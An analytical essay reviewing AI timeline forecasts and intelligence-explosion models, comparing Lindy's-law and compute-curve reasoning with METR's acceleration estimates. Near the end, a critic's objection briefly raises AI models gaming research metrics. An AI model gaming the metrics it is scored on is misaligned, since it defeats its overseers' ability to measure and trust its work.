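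In November the forecasts moved sharply earlier. The main reason was METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI itself was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher at some point in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. A company with such an AI would rather lose all its human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this a 50% chance before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their separate methods gave these dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher:

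| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the August model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the methods rely heavily on evidence from one company. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1- to 2.9-fold depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4-fold when models from other laboratories are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speedup to AI, and other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

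The last method has a further problem. Even the most aggressive version of the August model gave a 1.7-fold speedup by November less than a 4% chance. Suppose an estimate like METR's would occur one time in twenty even if the true speedup were smaller. By Bayes' rule, someone who trusted the August model should think the speedup only about 45% likely to be real. Lifland and colleagues instead conclude that the model was wrong and look for its faults. That is reasonable, since they have other evidence of acceleration, but if the model was wrong, there is little reason to trust its date of February 2027.

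### Counting the years without AGI

In his 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College founded the field of AI, and who has since received only yearly figures for research inputs and the news that AGI hasn't arrived. Davidson takes no view on how close AI is. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

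He starts from Laplace's rule of succession. After 64 years of failure, from 1956 to 2020, the rule gives AGI a 1 in 66 chance of arriving in the next year and a 20% chance of arriving by 2036. But the same rule would have given it a 50% chance in the field's very first year, so Davidson replaces the 50% with a "first-trial probability". To choose one, he looks at comparable cases, such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and settles on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If the first-trial probability is 1/X, the chance of success in the year after n failed years is

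1 / (X + n)

With X at 300 and n at 64, that is 1 in 364, and the chance by 2036 is 4%.

Years may be the wrong thing to count, because the field now does far more work in a year than it did in 1960. Davidson repeats the calculation with a trial defined as a fixed percentage increase in total researcher-years, and again with one defined as a fixed percentage increase in the compute used for the largest systems. Both inputs were growing fast, so the years to 2036 would contain many trials. The table gives the chance of AGI by 2036:

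| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

His central forecast gives 30% weight to each kind of trial and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. This yields an 8% probability of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100, with plausible alternatives for 2036 ranging from 1% to 18%.

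Davidson also tried versions in which researchers must achieve several goals before AGI arrives. These lower the chance of AGI in the first decades but give much the same figure for 2036, because they make no assumption about how many goals researchers had achieved by 2020. The answer depends most on the first-trial probability, for which the evidence is weakest. In this framework, someone could put the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% only if they would have believed in 1956 that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

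The calendar-year version is Lindy's law with about 300 imaginary years of failure added at the start. Its median wait for AGI, counted from 2020, is 363 years, and another six years without AGI lower the next year's chance only from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370. Progress short of AGI doesn't change the forecast, so it would stay the same even if AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. Davidson offers the result as a starting point to combine with other evidence, and it works much better as that than as a finished forecast.

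### Waiting for another transformer

In his 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that language models can never become AGI, but disputes that AGI must therefore be far off. The transformer arrived nine years ago, so Lindy's law gives a median of nine more years until the next advance as large, with a lower quartile of three years. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median is sixteen years and the lower quartile is five. He concludes that even people who think AI needs an advance of either size should see a 25% chance of it within three to five years.

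The arithmetic is right, but the same formula also gives a 25% chance that the next transformer takes more than 27 years. The result depends on the choice of reference class, too. If k advances of a certain kind occurred in the past T years, and every constant hazard rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of seeing no more of them in the next t years is

(T / (T + t))^(k+1)

With k at zero this is Lindy's law. Other reference classes, some from Alexander's own list of landmarks, give quite different waits:

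| Reference class | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None as large as the transformer since 2017 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| None as large as deep learning since 2010 | 5 | 16 | 48 |
| Three large advances since the perceptron of 1957 (multi-layer networks, deep learning, the transformer) | 5 | 13 | 29 |
| Three advances since 2010 (the transformer, chatbot training, reasoning) | 1 | 3 | 7 |
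| No cure for catastrophic forgetting since 1989 | 12 | 37 | 111 |

The last row is the most awkward for Alexander. Many sceptics name a particular missing component, and for them the count should start when researchers first looked for it. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, which makes 37 years of failure rather than nine. A defender could answer that most of the effort came after 2012, so earlier years should count for little. Alexander similarly says that the number of researchers has grown so fast that Lindy's law is best treated as an upper bound. Both replies are fair, but they replace a simple rule with a judgement about effort.

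He also assumes that one advance will be enough. Suppose AI needs two, each as large as the transformer and with the same unknown hazard rate. The chance of getting both within t years is (t / (9 + t))². The lower quartile rises from three years to nine and the median from nine years to about 22. The chance of success within three years falls from 25% to 6%.

Second, he argues that little time will pass between the discovery and its use. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but laboratories spent most of those years building up computing power, which they now have. If scaling ever stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while laboratories try existing proposals, and then progress to resume where it left off.

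Reasoning models are good evidence for this, since capabilities rose faster as soon as they appeared. But that method was added to existing language models and ran on the same chips. A component that replaces the transformer might suit those chips badly, as capsule networks did. A stock of chips also wouldn't help much with the continually learning agents that Sutton and Javed want to build. If the next advance takes as long to exploit as the transformer did, the lower quartile for a useful product is eight years instead of three.

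The two steps are also hard to reconcile. If a working proposal already exists, the wait after a stall is months, and nine years is far too long. But scaling won't resume within months if no such proposal exists. Alexander's explanation is that laboratories won't risk new paradigms while the old one still works, which would make the past nine years a poor measure of how fast a serious search would go. This explanation has some merit, although AMI Labs is already searching for a new paradigm.

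### Forecasts that mix the models

Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours argued in 2025 that AGI will arrive by about 2030 or else much later, because money, chips, electricity and researchers can't keep growing at their present rate for much longer. To illustrate, suppose the effective compute needed for AGI is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next twelve factors of ten, and that effective compute grows tenfold a year from 2027 to 2030 and then doubles each year. The chance of arrival is then about 8% a year through 2030, or 33% in total, and 2.5% a year after that. The median falls in 2037, though that year is no more likely than any other in the 2030s.

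This is a pure curve model with no missing component, yet its long tail looks like Lindy's law. The shape of such a tail alone doesn't show whether the forecaster expects a shortage of ideas or of electricity. The argument also depends on the slowdown arriving roughly on schedule, but sales of AI computing power were still growing fast in October 2026, and AI that does research could relieve the shortage of researchers.

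Ord thinks forecasters should hold "broad" timelines rather than short or long ones, because well-informed people have disagreed for years and each of them is very unsure. He points to Kokotajlo, a leading advocate of short timelines, who earlier in 2026 gave an 80% interval of 2027 to some time after 2050 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord's own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away.

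Ord presents this forecast as his judgement, but its late side almost exactly matches Lindy's law. With a median of 12 years, the law implies a 10% chance of waiting more than 108 years. Ord is more cautious on the early side, giving about a 20% chance of arrival within five years, compared with 29% under Lindy's law. Expert disagreement is a good reason for a wide interval, though a weaker one when some of the disagreement comes from different definitions. The timing of the experts' views also matters, since Ord wrote before the autumn's results in mathematics and METR's report.

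The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives much later dates. Its panel, polled in April and May, forecast when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with a record of accurate predictions, said 2047. These dates are late largely because the definition covers every such occupation, so they depend on the one AI masters last. Someone could accept these dates and still expect an Automated Coder in 2028.

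### When AI does the research

AI that speeds up AI research shortens timelines under both models. On the curve model, the trend becomes steeper, so every remaining threshold is reached sooner. On the missing-component model, the hazard rate rises because more research takes place each year. The open questions are how strong these effects are and whether they compound.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from METR's estimate. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as on better methods. If progress as a whole doubles without extra compute, the improvement in methods must have sped up by more than that, perhaps two- to threefold. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then with compute fixed,

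speed of finding methods ∝ √labour

so labour must have grown four- to ninefold. Each new method is also harder to find than the last, so keeping up the faster pace requires more labour still. Cotra arrives at about tenfold, with much uncertainty, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. She concludes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

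The same figures can support the opposite view. If it takes ten times the labour to go twice as fast, the returns to labour are steeply diminishing. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimated in September that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. In one simple model of the loop, each gain in capability speeds up research enough to produce a further gain s times as large, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − s) times the original gain, and the loop sustains itself only when s reaches 1. If the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak, s is between 0.1 and 0.2, and feedback adds 11% to 25% to progress from other sources.

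Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, lists Naam's four grounds: AI could automate only short pieces of the research process, returns were diminishing, progress needed exponentially more money and compute, and there was no sign yet of acceleration. The last now looks weakest, because METR reported less than six weeks later that the pace had doubled. Mowshowitz adds that METR saw no strong diminishing returns that would stop the pace from rising further. The claim that AI could automate only short pieces of research is also weakening. OpenAI reported in November that its agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The point about rising costs has held up better. Smith cites Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that progress had sped up but that each unit of it cost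 more than the last.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* reached roughly the opposite conclusion from Naam's. It compares the rate of software progress with the growth in research effort needed to sustain it, and finds that progress probably outpaces effort, so the loop could accelerate. Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as effort, which the paper measures by the number of human researchers. Suppose software efficiency doubles every year while the number of researchers doubles every two years. Each doubling of researchers then appears to bring two doublings of efficiency, and a self-sustaining loop needs only one. But if compute for experiments also grew 2.5-fold a year and mattered as much as labour, total effort grew by about 0.9 doublings a year. In that case, if AI doubles the labour while compute stays fixed, efficiency rises by only 0.55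 doublings and the loop fades out. The same history is consistent with either answer, and nobody outside the AI companies has good data on how well labour can replace compute.

Growth is also limited by the generation time, which is the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can approach infinity at a fixed date only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Suppose each generation of AI is twice as capable as the last. If the generations take 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on, infinitely many fit into a year. If they take 6, 3, 2 and 1.5 months, with the nth taking 6/n, growth is faster than exponential but never infinite on any date. If no generation can take less than a month, because a training run takes that long, capability ends up doubling once a month, which is still extraordinarily fast. Lifland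 and colleagues made a similar correction to their model in August, when they began to simulate the training runs needed to apply each software improvement. This lowered the model's estimate of the chance of a very fast takeoff.

Narayanan doubts that automation will translate into progress at all. He observes that many software companies now have AI write nearly all their code, but still need engineers and ship only moderately faster. He expects people to keep doing the essential but hard-to-specify work between tasks, and to remain the bottleneck. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, thinks AI research is different because so much of it can be checked. A program can measure how well a model predicts unseen text, or how fast it masters a new video game. He expects superintelligence by 2030. One of his critics, Cindy Wu, objects that defining a metric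 that a model can't game is most of the work.

In his reply, Patel cites a study he funded of data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. In that study, better data explained more of the progress in pre-training (the stage in which a model learns to predict text) than better designs did. The data improved mainly because machine-learning researchers filtered it better and generated more of it artificially, and Patel thinks AI could take over that work. Since the work is incremental, the study is better evidence for faster steady improvement than for new components.

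Cotra's figures give a rough estimate of how much AI could shorten the wait for a missing component. If AI multiplies labour tenfold and experiments limit the gain to the square root of that, research goes about three times as fast. If the hazard rate rises in proportion, Alexander's median wait for an advance as large as the transformer falls from nine years to about three, and his lower quartile from three years to about one. This holds only if AI is as good at finding such an advance as it is at the rest of research. If no program can score the missing idea, the hazard rate may hardly rise, and the forecast keeps most of its long tail.
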